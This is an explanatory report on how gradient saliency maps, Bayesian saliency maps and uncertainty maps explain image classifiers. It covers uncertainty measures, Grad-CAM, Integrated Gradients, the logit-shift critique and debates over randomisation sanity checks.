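# Saliency, Bayesian saliency and uncertainty maps as explanations of image classifiers

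## Background: classifiers, plausible networks and measures of uncertainty

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "tumour". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Nobody can tell why a network made a decision by looking at millions of weights, so researchers have developed heat maps, laid over the input picture, that mark the pixels relevant to the output.

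This report discusses three kinds of heat map. A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive the score for a class is to each pixel. A Bayesian saliency map averages these maps over many networks that are plausible given the training data. An uncertainty map divides the classifier's uncertainty among the pixels instead of explaining the predicted class.

The term "saliency map" also has an older use. In vision science, and in the parts of computer vision that draw on it, a saliency map predicts where people look first in a scene, and researchers check it against eye-tracking recordings. The maps discussed here describe a particular trained network instead, and their brightest region can be a patch of background that no person would glance at.

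### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, and the last layer returns one number per class, the logit, which is the raw score for that class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network typical of the time, with 1,000 logits, that they had trained on 1.2 million pictures.

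A logit can be negative and has no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise while the cat logit stays the same, if the other logits fall. When Simonyan and colleagues generated pictures typical of a class, they maximised the logit because the probability could be maximised by lowering the other classes' logits.

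The maps also need the gradient. If one pixel value changes by a tiny amount while all the others stay fixed, the change in the logit divided by the change in the pixel value approaches the partial derivative $\partial z_c/\partial x_i$ as the change shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each pixel value. For a linear classifier, $z_c = w_c^{T}x + b_c$, the gradient is the weight vector $w_c$ and is the same for every picture. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture and describes the network's behaviour only for pictures very close to the one at hand. Computing the gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the derivatives for all pixels in a single backward pass.

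The gradient of a class's logit can differ substantially from the gradient of its probability. A small rise in the class's own logit raises its probability $p_c$ by $p_c(1-p_c)$ times as much. This factor is about 0.22 when $p_c = 0.67$ and about 0.01 when $p_c = 0.99$. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of the probability can therefore be close to zero at every pixel, even though the logit responds strongly to some pixels.

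### One trained network among many

Training returns one set of weights, but the data rarely determine that set uniquely. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when many different weight settings reach the same performance on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

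To test whether the differences matter, D'Amour and colleagues repeated training while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then stress-tested the networks, for instance on pictures from a different source than the training data. Networks that had performed equally well on held-out data performed differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. Two networks that differ only in their seed can even depend on different shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the label in the training data, so a heat map computed from one network may not describe the other.

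Bayesian statistics offers a way to treat all these networks together. One starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight settings that expresses what seems reasonable before any data arrive, often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$, the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels:

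$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The result is the posterior. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe it as capturing the set of plausible parameters given the data. A Bayesian prediction lets every weight setting predict and averages the probabilities, weighting each by its posterior probability:

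$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes ordinary training as an extreme case of Bayesian averaging that replaces the posterior with a single spike at the best weights found. This does little harm if the data determine the weights closely. With modern networks they usually don't, and the settings that remain plausible represent substantively different hypotheses about the data. Averaging changes the result most in this situation.

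The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an integral over every possible setting of millions of weights. Nobody can compute this integral for a network of practical size, and *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) still describes exact computation of the posterior as generally infeasible for modern deep networks. In practice, researchers use a few posterior samples, which are sets of weights drawn from the posterior or, far more often, from a substitute for it. Most work on heat maps uses one of three substitutes.

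**Mean-field variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution in which each weight has its own average and spread and varies independently of the rest. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, train the averages and spreads together to bring this distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. This doubles the number of quantities to learn, and the independence assumption rules out any correlation between weights.

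**Monte Carlo dropout** builds on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that if dropout stays active at prediction time, each pass through the network amounts to a draw from an approximate posterior. The method runs the same picture through the network perhaps twenty times and averages the outputs. It requires no retraining if the network was already trained with dropout.

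**Deep ensembles** are the simplest of the three methods. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Each network requires a complete training run.

Researchers disagree about whether the members of an ensemble count as posterior samples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one weight setting is right and averages over several only because the data have not yet identified it, whereas an ensemble combines models to get a stronger one. They also doubted the Bayesian reading of dropout, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and practitioners often fix the dropout rate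 without consulting the data. Wilson and Izmailov reject the contrast between ensembles and Bayesian averaging. In their experiments, ensembles came closer to the true Bayesian average than standard Bayesian methods did, apparently because separate starting points lead to quite different solutions, while the standard methods tend to explore the area around one solution. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an ensemble should collapse towards a single solution as data accumulate, just as a posterior does.

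For heat maps, what a set of networks is called matters less than how well it covers the plausible networks. Five networks are five points in a space of millions of dimensions, and any average or variance over them leaves out the plausible networks they miss.

### Measures of uncertainty

Gal and Ghahramani warn against using a classifier's highest softmax probability, the obvious measure, to judge its confidence. In their example, a single network can assign a probability of 1 to a picture unlike anything in its training data, merely because it extends a trend beyond the region where it had evidence. Other plausible networks might extend the trend differently, and the softmax output of one network doesn't reflect that.

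Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, because it had too few relevant examples to determine its weights, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a model that predicts coin flips, for which the best prediction remains fifty-fifty however many flips it has trained on.

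The standard measures rest on entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose there are $S$ posterior samples, let $p_s(c)$ be the probability that sample $s$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p(c)$ be the average of these over the samples. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and measures total uncertainty:

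$$H = -\sum_{c}\bar p(c)\,\ln \bar p(c)$$

Expected entropy takes the entropy of each sample first and averages afterwards:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(-\sum_{c} p_s(c)\,\ln p_s(c)\Big)$$

Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy, $I = H - \bar H$. Expected entropy is usually interpreted as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and mutual information as the epistemic part.

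Two examples, each with two classes and two posterior samples, show why the order of averaging matters. In the first example, both samples give class 1 a probability of 0.5. In the second, one sample gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01.

| Probability of the first class | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
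| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averages are identical, so predictive entropy is too, at its two-class maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Only mutual information distinguishes the first case, where every sample gives the two classes equal probability, from the second, where each sample gives one class a probability near 1 but the samples differ on which class. The first case is what one expects from a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and Smith and Gal observe that such ambiguous pictures have high predictive entropy and low mutual information.

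Mutual information is also the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) expresses it as the expected distance between the posterior before and after the labelled picture is added to the training set. In the second case above, the two networks start out equally plausible. If the label is the first class, Bayes' rule shifts the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the network that predicted it, a gain of 0.637 nats, which is the figure in the table. In the first case, the label would not change the odds.

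If every sample confidently gives the same wrong answer, predictive entropy is low, and so is mutual information, which can never exceed it. Mutual information also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, so an ensemble of five can register at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats of disagreement, while predictive entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9 nats. The samples themselves may also be poor. When Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network across a compressed space of digit images, they found gaps where the network failed to capture the full Bayesian uncertainty.

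The formulas also don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty as cleanly as they appear to. A review, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), cites work in which the two measures failed to separate the two kinds properly. This could happen if every sampled network has learned too little about some type of picture and falls back on 0.5. The calculation then counts the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric, although more data would remove it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) also uses predictive entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty, while most of the literature uses it to measure total uncertainty.

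### One prediction per picture, or one per pixel

All these quantities describe a classifier's prediction for a whole picture. The classifier returns one list of probabilities per picture, so each picture has one predictive entropy and one mutual information, and its pixels have no separate confidence values.

Unlike an image classifier, a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel ("road", "pavement", "car"). It returns a separate list of probabilities for each pixel, from which one can compute that pixel's entropy. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality* (2018) does this with 20 dropout passes and obtains a map at the resolution of the input. A bright pixel in this map is one whose own label is uncertain. In the street scenes of Kendall and Gal, aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the boundaries of objects and for objects far from the camera, while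 epistemic uncertainty was higher at pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to segment.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) includes an example from pathology in which a tissue slide is cut into small patches. A classifier judges whether each patch is cancerous, with an uncertainty for each judgement. Together, these uncertainties form a map of confidence across the slide. The map comes from running the classifier once per patch, so each patch still has only one uncertainty value.

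An ordinary classifier gives a single uncertainty value for the whole picture, so making a per-pixel map requires a rule for dividing that value among the pixels. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) call this task uncertainty attribution in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. The resulting heat map can look just like one from a segmentation network, but its values are shares of the uncertainty about the whole picture and depend on the rule used to divide it.

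## What a gradient saliency map says about a pixel

Methods that divide uncertainty among pixels often adapt tools first developed to explain a class score. The simplest is the gradient saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which ranks pixels by how strongly the class logit responds to small changes in their values.

### Computing the map

Very close to a given picture $x_0$, a linear function approximates the logit of a deep network:

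$$z_c(x)\approx z_c(x_0)+\sum_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-x_{0,i})$$

The derivatives at $x_0$ take the place of a linear classifier's weights. Simonyan and colleagues compute them for one class, normally the one with the highest logit. A colour picture has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel $k$. They take the absolute value of each and keep the largest, so the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ has the saliency

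$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Both operations discard information. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 (red), −0.9 (green) and 0.1 (blue) has a saliency of 0.9, and so does a pixel with derivatives of 0.9, 0 and 0. More green in the first pixel would lower the logit and more red in the second would raise it, but the two look equally bright on the map.

A small change in the colour of a bright pixel would therefore move the logit a lot, in either direction. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program extended both by colour. The resulting boxes were wrong for 46.4 per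 cent of pictures, with five guesses allowed. The winner, which had trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9 per cent. This is a good result for a network trained only on class labels, and it shows that bright pixels tend to fall on or near the object, but not that they are the reason for the decision.

The formula contains only one logit, so it does not compare the class with any other class. Even so, the paper also calls the highlighted areas discriminative for the class, and many later authors repeat this.

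### Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Three widely used methods produce cleaner pictures, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for all three.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on an inner layer of the network instead of the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^1,\dots,A^K$ of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell. It then averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

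$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Finally, it adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

Suppose there are two 2×2 feature maps. The first has a 4 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 3 in the bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, so after the ReLU only the top left quarter of the picture is bright. The bottom right quarter lowered the logit, but it looks the same as the quarters that had no effect.

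Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, so it highlights a region only if the region contains a pattern that the network detects. The map's resolution is low. In the widely used VGG networks, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the map can't distinguish pixels within a block of about 16 by 16.

SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise by averaging. It makes $N$ copies of the picture, adds different random noise $g_n$ to each, and averages their maps:

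$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n),\qquad g_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be the plain gradient or another map. SmoothGrad varies the image and keeps the network fixed, whereas a Bayesian saliency map varies the network.

Integrated Gradients compares the picture $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often a black picture. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the picture, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

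$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the output to be explained. The values add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, which is the property of completeness. For a linear classifier they reduce to $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this amount in their linear example, which would violate completeness.)

### Sensitivity, contribution and discriminative evidence

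A pixel can matter to a classification in several senses. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the current logit the pixel produced, relative to some baseline, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines attribution this way. A pixel can also be discriminative evidence, meaning that it raises the logit of one class above the logits of the others.

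A classifier with three input pixels and two classes is enough to tell them apart. Its class scores are $z_{\text{cat}}=3x_1+2x_2+x_3$ and $z_{\text{dog}}=3x_1-x_3$. In the example picture, the first and third pixels are white (1) and the second is black (0). We measure contributions relative to a black picture.

| Pixel | Value | Sensitivity of cat logit | Contribution to cat logit | Contribution to cat's lead over dog |
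|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The logits are 4 for cat and 2 for dog, so the probability of "cat" is about 0.88. A saliency map of the cat logit is brightest at $x_1$, which raises both logits equally and so does not help separate cats from dogs. The map also marks $x_2$, which added nothing to the cat logit but would if it were lighter. The map is dimmest at $x_3$, although that pixel accounts for the entire difference between the two logits.

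One difficulty with contribution is that it depends on the baseline. Relative to a white picture, $x_2$ would contribute −2 to the cat logit and the other two pixels would contribute nothing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this dependence with two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one of which encodes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The two networks have the same gradient maps, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them different maps because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. With a black picture as the baseline for both networks, Integrated Gradients gives identical maps.

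In a deep network, a pixel can contribute a lot to a logit even if changing the pixel slightly has no effect. Suppose a unit computes $u=\min(1,4x)$ from a pixel $x$, and the logit is $5u$. The unit saturates at 1 when $x$ reaches 0.25. If the pixel has the value 0.8, a slight change leaves the logit at 5, so the gradient is zero and the pixel is black on the saliency map. But setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the logit to 0. Integrated Gradients recovers this contribution because its path starts at 0. The gradient is 20 on the part of the path below 0.25 and zero on the rest, so it averages 6.25, and multiplying by the distance of 0.8 gives 5. SmoothGrad would recover some of the contribution only if its noise were strong enough to push the pixel below 0.25. A dark pixel on a gradient map may therefore be irrelevant, or it may contribute a lot through a saturated unit.

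The map also doesn't show how confident the classifier is. In the three-pixel example, an entirely black picture has logits of 0 and 0, so the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, but the gradient map is the same as before. A deep network's gradients vary from picture to picture, but software usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness, so maps of weak and strong gradients look alike.

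The map also does not show whether an equally good network would depend on the same pixels. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ had equal values in every training picture. A network with cat weights of 2 and 3 on these pixels, instead of 3 and 2, would have given the same outputs on all of those pictures, but its map would be brightest at $x_2$.

### Adding one function to every logit

The problem with pixel $x_1$, which is bright on the map but useless for telling the classes apart, is a general one. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds an arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the picture to the logits of all classes. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays the same for every picture, but the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c+\nabla g$. The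 choice of $g$ can therefore make the map show anything without changing the classifier's predictions. In the example above, adding $g=-3x_1$ removes the first pixel from the cat map, while adding $g=10x_2$ makes the second pixel dominate it.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes this alteration to VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. The alteration didn't change the probabilities or the Grad-CAM maps computed from them, but it badly distorted the maps computed from the logits, which kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture.

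The argument also applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary training calculates the error from the probabilities, so the error is the same for every $g$. Penalties on large weights may rule out some extreme choices of $g$, but there is no reason to expect them to select the one that gives an informative map.

An obvious remedy is to explain the probability, or its logarithm, whose gradient is

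$$\nabla\ln p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels. The subtraction also makes the result depend on the other classes. In the three-pixel example, the log-probability of "cat" has derivatives of 0, 0.24 and 0.24, so the uninformative first pixel no longer appears in the saliency map.

However, this gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random effects of training can then dominate what remains. They also show that adding a small, rapid oscillation to the loss (the training error, here $-\ln p_c$) can greatly change its gradient. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$, and $m$ can be arbitrarily large. Two networks with almost identical probabilities can therefore have very different probability maps.

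Taking the difference between two logits, $z_c-z_k$, also cancels $g$, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. This requires choosing a rival class $k$, so the map shows only which pixels would move the decision between those two classes, for example from cat towards dog.

Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is puzzling if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. One can read $e^{z_c(x)}$ as proportional to the probability density of picture $x$ among pictures of class $c$. The logit gradient then points towards pictures more typical of the class, and it looks sensible when this implicit density resembles the real one.

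To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that brought the implicit density closer to the data, and another had a term that pushed it away. In a pixel-removal test, they then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. The maps were better when the density was more closely aligned with the data. More surprisingly, gradients from the aligned network identified the unimportant pixels of the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. However, alignment reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent.

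The shift argument shows that a logit map cannot, without further evidence, support a claim about why the classifier preferred one class to another. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces a harmful $g$, and the map still correctly describes how the logit responds to small changes. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all, which goes a little further than their argument requires.

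The argument has since appeared in the literature on uncertainty maps, where Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) propose a doubtful remedy. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, they say that FullGrad, which divides a network's output exactly between its input and its internal bias terms, overcomes the problem because its parts add up to the output. But if someone adds $g$ to the logit, FullGrad divides the altered logit just as exactly, and Srinivas and Fleuret, who devised FullGrad, include it among the methods that depend on individual logits. The shift argument does not apply to the networks of Jeong and colleagues because they compute probabilities without a softmax, not because of FullGrad.

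### Tests with randomised networks

In 2018, researchers often judged saliency methods by how convincing the pictures looked. But an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, can produce equally convincing pictures. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether a map changes when one destroys what the network has learned.

The model randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones. The cascading version randomises the layers in turn, from output to input, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the trained weights in the others. The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network is no better than chance on new pictures, so a map that explains the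 relation between pictures and labels ought to differ from the one for a network trained on the true labels. The experiments used the Inception v3 network on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. On an X-ray of a child's hand, it produced practically indistinguishable maps for a network with completely random weights and one trained to estimate bone age.

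In maps from Integrated Gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. But when the calculation kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomization fell to zero almost immediately.

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that the similarity arose because the group had dropped the signs and counted pixels that could not differ. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in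 a typical digit picture are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients assigns them zero whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries, in the same positions, are set to zero in both.

Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what one gets from multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers. With the signs restored, it dropped to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that although the experiment had failed to show that the method was untrustworthy, they had not shown that it was trustworthy.

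*Sanity Checks* responded by reporting the correlations both with and without signs, and the two sides now largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what matters. Adebayo and colleagues stress that people look at the maps as pictures, and that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly want to address the same danger with better displays that show positive and negative values in separate colours.

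Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found the source of the surviving outline by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, which contains the picture and doesn't depend on the weights. Without the factor, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was almost half that of the full version. The outline of the bird in the 2018 experiments therefore came largely from the photograph. This is a drawback of measuring contribution, because every map that multiplies by the input keeps some of the input's appearance.

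Two later papers criticise the tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task distorts the result. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a sensible map highlights it for a trained network and may well do so for a random one too. They built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so Guided Backpropagation passes on these tasks. This shows that a failure can depend on the task as well as on the method. However, the evidence is mainly example pictures, and it doesn't help someone whose classifier works on ordinary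 photographs, where Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly respond to the weights.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the prediction fell, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, even though it had failed the randomisation test and the plain gradient had passed.

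They give two explanations. First, the usual similarity score rewards noise, because two unrelated noisy maps have a similarity close to zero. A map of random dots would get an excellent score, and the gradients of deep networks resemble noise. Second, randomising the upper layers doesn't erase everything the network learned. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after the randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, random weights let the weaker group outweigh the stronger with a probability of at most about 6 per cent. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer can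 barely change the logits.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the 2018 tests, that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend treating the result only as a pass or fail, since a larger change in the map doesn't mean a better explanation. They also concede a weakness in their blurring test, which feeds the network unnatural pictures. The plain gradient map therefore meets a minimum requirement, and part of its good score may come from noise.

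Researchers still use the 2018 procedure on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and process them together instead of sliding filters across it. Randomising HiT's layers from the top down changed its maps considerably, and their correlations with the original maps were low. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses. By the reasoning of Binder and colleagues, the result supports only the weaker conclusion that HiT's maps depend on its weights. HiT was also designed for interpretability, so the result doesn't settle how plain gradient maps behave on standard vision transformers.

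## Averaging saliency over many plausible networks

The randomisation tests compare a trained network with a random one. A different problem arises when two trained networks fit the same pictures equally well but have different saliency maps. This is true of the three-pixel classifier with cat weights of 3, 2 and 1 and its rival with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Bykov and colleagues therefore treat the map as uncertain.

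### The explanation distribution

For a fixed picture $x$ and fixed weights $w$, a saliency method returns one map, $R_w(x)$. If the weights follow the posterior, the maps follow a distribution too, which Bykov and colleagues call the explanation distribution. To sample from it, one draws a set of weights, computes the map of that network in the usual way, and repeats. In symbols,

$$p(R\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int \delta\big(R-R_w(x)\big)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

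where $\delta$ puts all the probability on the single map that network $w$ produces. Bykov and colleagues print the integral without the $\delta$, which taken literally gives the average map and not the distribution. An earlier statement of the idea, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), includes it.

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the exact distribution for a linear model. If the posterior for $w_i$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the contribution $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ of pixel $i$ also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_i(x_i-x'_i)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i|x_i-x'_i|$. With $\mu_i=3$, $\sigma_i=0.5$ and a black baseline, a white pixel contributes 3 give or take 0.5, and a dark grey pixel of value 0.2 contributes 0.6 give or take 0.1. A black pixel contributes exactly 0 even if its weight is very uncertain, so a small spread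 does not always mean that the networks agree on the weight.

The Bayesian saliency map is the mean of this distribution, which one estimates from $S$ posterior samples:

$$\bar R(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R_{w_s}(x)$$

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls the same quantity a Bayesian explanation. For the two three-pixel networks, its values are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The procedure works with any saliency method and any source of posterior samples, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of samples. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a stable result.

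### When the mean map explains the mean predictor

A saliency map of one network explains that network's output, but it is less clear what an average of maps from many networks explains. Bykov and colleagues show that for some methods the mean map is exactly the map of the mean predictor, the function that averages the outputs of all the networks.

The proof needs a saliency method $T$ that is linear and treats every network in the same way. Linear means that the map of a weighted sum of two functions is the same weighted sum of their maps. For two networks with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, it follows at once that

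$$T\big[\tfrac12 f_1+\tfrac12 f_2\big]=\tfrac12\,T[f_1]+\tfrac12\,T[f_2]$$

The left side is the map of the mean predictor and the right side is the mean of the two maps. The same step works for any number of networks because the gradient is linear, meaning that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. In the three-pixel example, the average of the two cat logits is $2.5x_1+2.5x_2+x_3$, and its gradient is 2.5, 2.5 and 1, as before.

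The paper's Theorem 1 states the result for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0, the simplest version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path and multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$. Both operations are linear, provided that every network uses the same baseline. The mean map therefore still satisfies completeness, meaning that its pixel values add up to the difference between the mean predictor's outputs for the picture and for the baseline. LRP passes the output back through the network, at each layer dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. On networks with ReLU units, LRP-0 gives the same values as multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

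The theorem holds only for almost every picture, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. For any one network, the pictures that put a unit at zero have zero volume in the space of pictures, and averaging over networks does not change this. An average over infinitely many networks also requires exchanging a derivative with an integral, which is valid only if the gradients don't grow too large. The proof omits this condition, but it doesn't matter for the finite samples that people use in practice.

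In practice, the theorem saves memory, because one can load each network in turn, compute its map and add it to a running total. Differentiating the mean predictor directly means holding all the networks and their intermediate calculations in memory at once.

The mean predictor differs from the network with the average weights. Take a network with one weight, $f_w(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, two posterior samples, $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the input $x=2$. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the mean map has the value 0.5. The average weight is 0, and a network with that weight has an output and gradient of 0 for every input. Bykov and colleagues compare their explanations with the ordinary explanation from the average-weight network. That explanation may often be close to the mean map, since *How Much Can I Trust You?* reports that a standard LRP map behaves much like the mean or median of the explanation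 distribution.

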